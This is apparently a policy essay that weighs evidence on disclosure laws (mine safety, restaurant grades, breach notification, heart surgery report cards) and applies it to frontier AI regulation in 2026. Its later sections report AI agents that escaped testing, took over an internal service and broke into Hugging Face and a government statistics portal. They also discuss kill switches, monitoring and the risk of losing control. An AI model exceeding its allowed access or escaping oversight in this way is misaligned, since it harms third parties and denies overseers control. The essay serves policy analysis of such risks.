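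Disclosure usually changes behaviour only if every link in the chain holds. If each of four links held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would hold about 24% of the time. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen policies, found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users, so these schemes tend to fail early, between publication and use. Companies sometimes act without the middle links, though. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public or the press had reacted to the figures.

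### Putting the facts where people look

American mines show how much it matters where information is published. Mine operators already had to report safety information to a federal agency, which put it on its website. Congress then required companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat their safety violations and deaths in their financial reports, and to file a separate notice when they received certain orders (SEC, *Mine Safety Disclosure*, 2011). The information was already public, so any change in safety came from also publishing it in financial filings.

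*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the Securities and Exchange Commission with mines whose owners don't. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Investors seem to be the reason, since mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent-danger order in a securities filing as when the order appeared only on the mine safety agency's website.

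Injury figures from mines are unreliable. In Illinois, the UIC MINER Center's *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting* found that 71% of mining-related compensation claims were missing from the federal reports. If companies became more reluctant to report injuries once investors could see the figures, part of the 13% fall in reported injuries would reflect underreporting. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by nearly as much, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

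Restaurant hygiene grades inform customers even closer to the moment they choose, on a card in the window. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that diners had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades, and officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the debates that researchers identified.

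Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) had assumed the result was right and were planning their own trial in Seattle. Their paper, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. As the outbreak faded, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had introduced grades. When the researchers used those counties for comparison and corrected the statistical model, they no longer found an effect of grading.

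Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced against central and northern California, and that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no statistically significant ones. Ho and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because the southern counties shared the outbreak and admissions had begun to fall before 1998. They didn't challenge the findings on inspection scores and diners, so the grades may well have made restaurants cleaner, but there is little evidence that they reduced hospital admissions.

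*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, provides some further evidence that the placement of information matters. It found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst ones cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

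### Customers or regulators?

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organizations to tell people when somebody had stolen their personal data. People who know about a theft can freeze their credry, and having to send customers an embarrassing letter gives companies a reason to improve security. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and the different dates on which states adopted their laws.

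Later researchers disagree about whether and how the laws work. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of data over the longer term. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that companies had significantly fewer breaches and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. Breach counts are an unreliable way to settle the question because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, the laws themselves cause more breaches to be recorded, so the number can rise while security improves. Any count of AI incidents will have the same problem in the first years after a reporting law.

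The threat of losing customers looks weak. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied 302 stores of an American retailer for 20 weeks around its disclosure of a large data breach and found no evidence that revenue fell. This is only one retailer, but its customers had good reason to go elsewhere.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) examined the laws' provisions separately. For each state that adopted a provision, he compared identity theft after adoption with a weighted average of states that hadn't adopted it, choosing the weights to match the state's earlier record of identity theft.

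| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Company must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Law sets a time limit for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Company must notify even if it judges the risk of harm to be low | +4.9% |

The largest effects come from deadlines and from notifying institutions that have more expertise than ordinary consumers. The effect of notifying institutions is the most encouraging result for AI reporting duties, because the main reader of a confidential incident report is also a government office. Kesari's method can't show what the regulators did with the notices, though, and a state attorney general can investigate a company for lax security. The increase in the last row is harder to interpret. People may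 stop paying attention when companies send too many notices, or the notices may prompt more complaints, although Kesari found little evidence for the second explanation. If the first is right, an AI reporting rule that covered every trivial failure could do harm.

### Better numbers or better behavior

Even when a company does respond, it may improve the published number more than the thing the number measures. The US Toxics Release Inventory, created after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, requires factories that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals to report each year how much they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s. Romanosky and colleagues summarize two studies that help explain the fall. James Hamilton found that the first publication cut companies' stock market value by an average of 0.3%, or $4.1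 million, in a day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen then found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most.

The overall decline is weaker evidence, because the inventory covered the whole country at once, leaving no untouched group to compare, and Congress tightened air pollution law in 1990. Companies also estimate their own releases. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the reports with government air monitors and found that the large drops companies reported didn't always show up in the measurements. A factory that falls just below the reporting threshold also drops out of the total, even though it still pollutes.

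Heart surgery is the clearest case of harm. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons could improve their scores by turning away the sickest patients. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see signs of illness that the databases don't record.

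A hypothetical hospital shows why the published death rate can mislead. Suppose it sees 800 lower-risk patients, 2% of whom die after surgery, and 200 very ill patients, 20% of whom die after surgery and 40% without it. If its surgeons operate on everyone, 56 patients die, a death rate of 5.6%. If they refuse the very ill, the published rate falls to 2% (16 deaths among 800 patients). But 80 of the 200 patients they turn away also die, so total deaths rise from 56 to 96.

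Earlier studies that credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements had counted only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues instead followed all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so their selection of patients for surgery couldn't skew this group. The report cards did help match sicker patients with suitable hospitals, but surgeons shifted operations toward healthier people, costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. In a 1996 survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

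Dranove and colleagues limited their conclusions to the short run, and later reviews are more favourable. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest improvements in some outcomes, along with continued avoidance of high-risk patients. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) finds that reviews are mostly positive but that the underlying studies differ too much to be sure. Patients seem to have played a small part. According to *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, cardiologists surveyed after two decades of publication said they didn't discuss the scores with patients.

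An AI company could likewise improve its record without improving safety, for example by not testing for an ability it would rather not find.

### How large the effects were

| Policy | Strongest evidence that it worked | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Companies whose shares fell most cut emissions most | Companies estimate their own releases |
| Restaurant grades | 20% fewer hospital admissions | The same fall in nearby counties without grades |
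| Breach notification | 6% less identity theft from breaches; about 10% less where companies must tell a regulator | Conflicting evidence on whether breaches fell |
| Heart surgery report cards | Better matching of patients and hospitals | Worse outcomes for the sickest patients |
| Mine safety in financial reports | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | Mines miss many injuries in their reports |

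Where disclosure worked, it reduced harm by roughly 5% to 13%. That is a good return for an inexpensive policy, and it supports the weak version of the low-regret claim. The strong version requires a much larger reduction. In the invented example used earlier, disclosure had to prevent about 38% of the loss from a sudden jump to beat licensing. If it prevented 13%, its worst regret would be about twice that of licensing.

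The comparison with frontier AI is rough because these studies measure steady reductions in routine harm. With AI, a single report that led officials to stop one catastrophe could prevent nearly all of the loss, and an average over thousands of mines can't show how likely that is.

### Candor in exchange for protection

Aviation offers a model of reporting that doesn't depend on embarrassing anyone. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976, collects reports of such near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

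NASA runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, so reports don't go to the regulator that could punish the people who write them. NASA removes names and identifying details, warns the industry of hazards and publishes the reports in a searchable database. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

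The aviation reporting system has received well over a million reports. Nobody can say precisely how many crashes it has prevented, because it covers the whole country and flying became safer for many reasons. But it collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody, which public disclosure rules tend to miss because people have little reason to publish them.

California's incident reports are confidential too, but SB 53 gives companies no protection for filing them. The law's internal reporting channels for employees are closer to the aviation model, but each operates inside a single company, so a warning may stay there, as one did in 1974. NASA's method would be difficult to copy in full because a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, while only a few companies train frontier models. In July 2026, for example, an anonymous report that a developer's agents had broken into a company that hosts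 AI models would have pointed to very few suspects.

### Would it work for frontier AI?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that people get far more disclosures about things like mortgages, medical treatment and privacy than they could ever read, and that legislators keep adding more because each looks harmless alone and costs the state almost nothing. They once cited the Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades as a success, but later doubted the reported fall in hospital admissions.

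Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument concerns ordinary consumers who get dense forms at a bad moment. But a few hundred specialists can read every document that frontier developers publish, and the Midas Project found OpenAI's missing risk tiers using only two of its documents. Their point that a cheap law lets legislators appear to have acted applies more directly to frontier AI.

One feature shared by the policies that worked is that they covered frequent events that people could compare. Inspectors visit mines and restaurants repeatedly, so a bad record stands out. Severe AI incidents are rare, which makes it hard to learn whether a law helps. Suppose a disclosure law cuts the underlying rate from five a year to four. If incidents occur at random, researchers would need about 35 years of records before the law and another 35 after it for an even chance of distinguishing the improvement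 from luck. If 100 smaller incidents a year fell to 80, they would need less than two years on each side. Reporting near misses would therefore also help legislators find out whether the law was worth keeping.

Disclosure also works better with a simple measure, such as tons of a chemical or a letter grade from A to C, though even letter grades can be unreliable. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in the grading, including large differences between inspectors in New York. AI safety has no measure as settled as a hygiene score. Outside groups rank developers on how much they disclose, but a company can be open about a dangerous model. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when experts disagree on a measure, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency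 lacks the capacity to run the scheme. All three conditions describe frontier AI in 2026 fairly well.

Readers also need to be able to act on what is disclosed. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can walk to the next restaurant, and a business can switch to another AI model. But the victim of an AI-enabled hack may never have bought anything from the developer, just as people living downwind of a chemical plant may not buy its products. A government has to act for these people, and it can do so only if the law gives it the power. The European Commission can restrict a model, while California's emergency office can mostly just pass a report on to someone else.

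Finally, someone has to be able to penalise the company for what it discloses. In mining, investors did this. Some AI companies already tell investors about safety in securities filings, and the mining evidence suggests that requiring incident reports in those filings would be an inexpensive improvement. But investors may not always see a danger as bad news. An imminent-danger order at a mine means lost production, whereas a report that a model can hack at an expert level, or that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, also means that the company may be ahead of its rivals, and its shares could rise. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for hiding a danger, but not for the danger itself.

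Disclosure suits risks that people can reasonably handle in different ways, such as calories on a menu. Weil and colleagues say a ban may be better when uneven responses would leave the public exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. A model that could help cause mass deaths is much more like mercury than calories, because one careless company could put everyone at risk however well its competitors responded.

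Disclosure rules can improve, but slowly. Mary Graham, who helped describe the action cycle, warns in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that AI transparency is no quick fix and that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer. The US financial reporting laws of the 1930s at first had no standard format and left out banks and railroads. They became effective as investors, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on them and Congress strengthened them after each crisis. If AI progress is gradual, the state laws could develop similarly. If it is sudden, companies and officials will have to rely on whichever version is in force.

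## Did the disclosures of 2026 lead governments to act in time?

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and every government could read about it the same day. By early December, 137 days later, officials had asked many questions, opened an investigation, filed a lawsuit and proposed some strong new rules. But no government in the United States, the EU, Britain or Australia seems to have placed a new binding duty on AI developers in response.

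| Date | Response | Days since the attack began (11 July) | Days since OpenAI's announcement (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing | 30 | 20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 | 41 | 31 |
| 24 August | The EU's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 44 | 34 |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom orders recommendations on new AI safety laws | 69 | 59 |
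| 30 September | California's Attorney General subpoenas OpenAI | 81 | 71 |
| By 14 October | The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic | 95 | 85 |
| 18 November | California publishes its recommendations | 130 | 120 |
| By 24 November | The European Commission sends both companies further questions | 136 | 126 |
| January 2027 | California's next governor plans to act on the recommendations | At least 174 | At least 164 |

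Governments took weeks to ask questions and months to propose rules. California's recommendations came 130 days after the attack began and 120 days after OpenAI's announcement. Even if the delay is counted from 26 May, when OpenAI first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, only 56 of its 176 days came before the announcement. A perfect reporting law would therefore have removed less than a third of the delay. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, capability grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the announcement and the recommendations.

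Some of these steps might have happened without the attack. Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its August requests to providers of general-purpose models three weeks after its enforcement powers began, so it may simply have been starting work. The link is clearer in California, where Newsom, in the order of 18 September, cited revelations that agents had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

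Washington moved fastest because it made a demand without passing a law. In October, after Anthropic disclosed its model's stray visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so a company that ignored the demand might face no penalty.

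Australia and Britain have not gone beyond recommendations. On 10 November, 145 days after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI cyber risks. Officials will consider time limits for reporting misaligned behavior, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty and set no start date. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which can recommend laws but not pass them, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a "power to stop".

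### From an order to a rule

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, puts no obligation on AI companies. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations;
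- having those organizations verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the incidents that had recently come to light.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the order revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047.

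Under a law Newsom signed earlier in September, California will certify independent verification organizations to assess AI models for safety risks. The order directs the agency to publish the certification criteria by 1 May 2027, the law's deadline. No organization is likely to be certified much before then, which is more than nine months after OpenAI's announcement. The agency has a separate deadline in December 2027, apparently for the state's new register of AI auditors.

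The recommendations came out on 18 November and went well beyond the four questions. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and the companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successor without human input.

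The September order had asked about a switch that companies would build, but not about giving the state the power to use it, and it hadn't mentioned self-improving AI. The change may be due to two months of further disclosures, including METR's finding, 13 days before the recommendations, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote the case for keeping regulation light while governments build their capacity, called the recommendations "excellent". That case allowed for substantive rules if dangerous systems were imminent, so Bullock may now think they are. Bullock was also pleased that the report included a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's office, however, describes a power to cap it. Unlike a ban, that power would have no effect until an official used it.

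All of this needs legislation. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly, saying that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI's announcement. Legislators could bring it into force sooner by passing it as an urgency bill, which takes a two-thirds vote. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

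### What a legal duty adds

Companies, victims, journalists and outside researchers supplied nearly all the public information that moved governments in 2026. SB 53 was meant to generate evidence for later policy, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, but in its first year most of the evidence Newsom cited came from elsewhere. California's emergency office may hold confidential reports that also influenced the recommendations, since the agency that wrote the recommendations consulted that office.

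Voluntary disclosure worked well in one case, the July attack. The public learned far more about the attack from OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research than it would have from an SB 53 incident report.

Other cases went badly. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's hacks. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell Australia's government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A reporting duty could have prevented both of OpenAI's mistakes by naming an office to contact and setting a deadline that ran while the company was still investigating.

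A legal duty to report also lets the recipient reject an inadequate report. OpenAI's report to the AI Office on the Hugging Face attack is the only known disclosure of these incidents made through a statutory channel, though lawyers doubt that OpenAI had to make it. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry that also covers Anthropic, and says it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from testing.

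OpenAI's report of one attack led to a broader Commission inquiry into two companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents each company has had, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

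California obtained the most information by compulsion. If its complaint against OpenAI is right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had made public. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the Attorney General subpoenaed the company after a series of incidents had become known, so somebody first had to disclose enough to make the Attorney General suspicious.

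On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 cover models in training and evaluation, but only for some conduct. Under the definition quoted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the conduct must be capable of bypassing a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information.

That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents accessed customer datasets. It probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report on 5 July, when agents had taken control of one of its own internal services, because no third party was yet involved. It might also leave out the Medicare portal, which held only aggregate figures. The wording in Newsom's order, "a range of loss-of-control incidents", could cover all three. A legislature that wants early warning should prefer Newsom's wording, since agents may take over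 a developer's own systems before they reach anyone else's.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to set security requirements for developers, for the services that host and run models, and for the organizations and people who use them. It supports government evaluations before release and promises proposals for "pacing the frontier", including government measures to help safety keep up with capabilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its own safety rules because of the agents' escape. These are promises and requests, and OpenAI can change its own rules again.

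### Who could have stopped the agents?

If OpenAI had reported the events of 5 July to both California and the EU before its agents entered Hugging Face, neither could have ordered the company to stop testing. California's emergency office had no such power, and the Commission's enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August. Officials could have called OpenAI, passed the report to federal agencies or warned other companies. A warning might have helped, but only if somebody had worked out which companies were at risk.

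Since August, the two offices have had very different powers.

| | California Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand more information from a developer | No power under SB 53 | Yes |
| Test a model | No | Yes |
| Order a company to restrict or withdraw a model | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Fine a company | Only the Attorney General, by suing | Yes, through the Commission |
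| Main use of an incident report | Review it, pass it on and summarize it yearly | Start an inquiry |

The AI Office's advantage is smaller for a model that is never released. The Commission can remove a product from the European market, but most of the activity in July came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Withdrawing GPT-5.6, the released model that was also involved, would have punished OpenAI without shutting down the prototype. If the Act covers internal models at all, fines and required safety measures would be more useful than a sales ban.

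The Commission has also used its powers cautiously. In late November it was still asking questions about a July attack. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests by using the whole "escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as training computation and test results.

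The AI Office can also learn of incidents that a developer hasn't reported. It has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, Mätzler writes.

California has fewer resources, since it expected to need only a few staff for SB 53, mostly for legal work. Ziosi and colleagues consider how to sort incident reports by urgency an important early choice, but even a perfect system would not enable officials to stop a dangerous test. The state has relied on its Attorney General, whose lawsuit could force OpenAI to act, but lawsuits take much longer than an agent needs to break into another company.

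### Losing the ability to act

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government could receive a report about advanced AI on time, believe it, and still be too late to act. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The paper describes a possible system of restraint in which states prohibit training runs above a set size, gather AI chips into monitored data centers and check on each other. It lists 15 developments that would make such a system harder or impossible. Barnett classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

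Governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, mostly because training is easier to detect than running the model afterward. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which a government can find. Running it takes one cluster of a few chips, and copies are easy to make. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a developer honestly deleted a dangerous model, no one knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

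Better algorithms make large training runs harder to spot. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in a little over four years at the slow end of that range, or in about 13 months at the fast end. A rule that monitors only large clusters would eventually miss such a run.

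Barnett adds that nobody can see the point of no return in advance, because no one knows before training a model what it will be able to do, or how many untracked chips are too many. Evidence that persuades a government might therefore arrive too late. Barnett recommends acting early, including mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, with audits and resident inspectors as further options. Governments would learn from reports when to restrain AI, but their ability to do so would come mostly from tracking chips. The abandoned American rule on training runs would have made owners report their largest clusters, which SB 53 does not require.

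Barnett is right only if three things are true. First, dangerous models must arrive before legislatures finish responding to ordinary warnings. That is plausible, since California will need at least several more months to pass a law in response to a July 2026 attack. Second, restraint must still be possible, which Barnett thinks requires the United States and China to accept intrusive inspections. Barnett concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept them today. Third, early action must not be very burdensome. Barnett calls the costs relatively small, but the proposals include location trackers that owners can't switch off and limits on direct sales of AI chips to small buyers. These would be a real burden on companies and universities that want their own chips, even if AI progress stalled.

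Barnett's definition of a dangerous model also causes a problem, because it includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Anthropic's current models might already qualify, since METR thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration in the company's research. If so, one of the changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse has already happened. Governments could no longer prevent that change and would need to control how companies use such models.

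The events of 2026 also give some reason to think that governments can be persuaded without a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, yet within four months officials in the state where many of the largest AI companies are based had recommended a shutdown power and limits on self-improving AI. Whether that is fast enough depends on how soon the danger comes, which Barnett says nobody can know.

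### Agreeing on the response in advance

The other way to save time is to decide how to respond before the report arrives. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies and governments have concentrated on preventing failures and hardly planned what to do together when prevention fails. A company may know what it will do when its own model passes a threshold, but not what its cloud provider, its competitors or the government will do. In a crisis, these groups would be discussing how to work together for the first time.

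Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Frontier developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test the plans in exercises. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential.

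An invented set of plans shows how this could have changed the events of July.

| Trigger | Response agreed in advance | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of a system outside their test | The developer suspends such tests until an outside reviewer clears them | OpenAI shut down the affected service on 5 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| A company reports a break-in by unidentified AI agents | Every large developer searches its own logs within 24 hours | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, and OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
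| A developer confirms that its agents attacked another company | A regulator pauses similar tests elsewhere until developers have checked for the same weakness | No regulator had that power |

The suspension would have mattered most because it might have prevented the attack. The 24-hour search would have saved about three days. Neither measure depends on officials interpreting a report correctly under pressure, because they would have agreed beforehand on what it meant.

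Other fields already work this way. The International Health Regulations require countries to report serious disease outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear regulators use a standard scale to communicate how severe an accident is. Mengesha also cites experiments with a game about climate change, in which players who didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay stopped cooperating, even if they wanted to cooperate. AI companies may likewise do too little if they are unsure of the danger and of each other's plans.

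Response plans work only if somebody thinks of the right scenario and the trigger is observable. People can observe whether agents have left the test environment, but they would argue about whether a model is close to automating AI research, as they did about Anthropic's threshold. Organizations also have to follow the plans. Mengesha thinks that sharing the plans could do much to ensure this without legal force, but also suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act. The bonds look necessary, because OpenAI seems to have broken its written promise to assign risk tiers. California could instead require these plans in safety frameworks, since SB 53 already lets the Attorney General sue a company that breaks its own framework.

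Mengesha also warns that organizations may file detailed plans that they can't or won't carry out, and that these plans could give everyone a false sense of security. A government's own plan has the same weakness. Until the government has legal power over models and tests, it can promise only to ask questions when a report arrives.

Barnett and Mengesha agree that governments shouldn't wait for consensus on the threat, but disagree about how many countries must take part. Barnett thinks restraint has to be global, because a dangerous model trained anywhere threatens everyone. Mengesha considers global agreement unrealistic for now and would start with a single country, a pair of allies or a group of companies. A local plan would probably be enough for an accident like the one in July, since a few companies controlled the test, the agents and the systems they attacked. It would do much less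 about a dangerous model trained in a country outside the agreement.

California's recommendations include parts of both ideas, a power to stop and a plan for stopping. The governor's summary doesn't define the emergency that would justify a shutdown, though Bullock says the recommendations give detailed guidance on this. If legislators leave that definition vague, the next governor may have to decide during an incident whether agents taking over a developer's internal service is serious enough to justify one.
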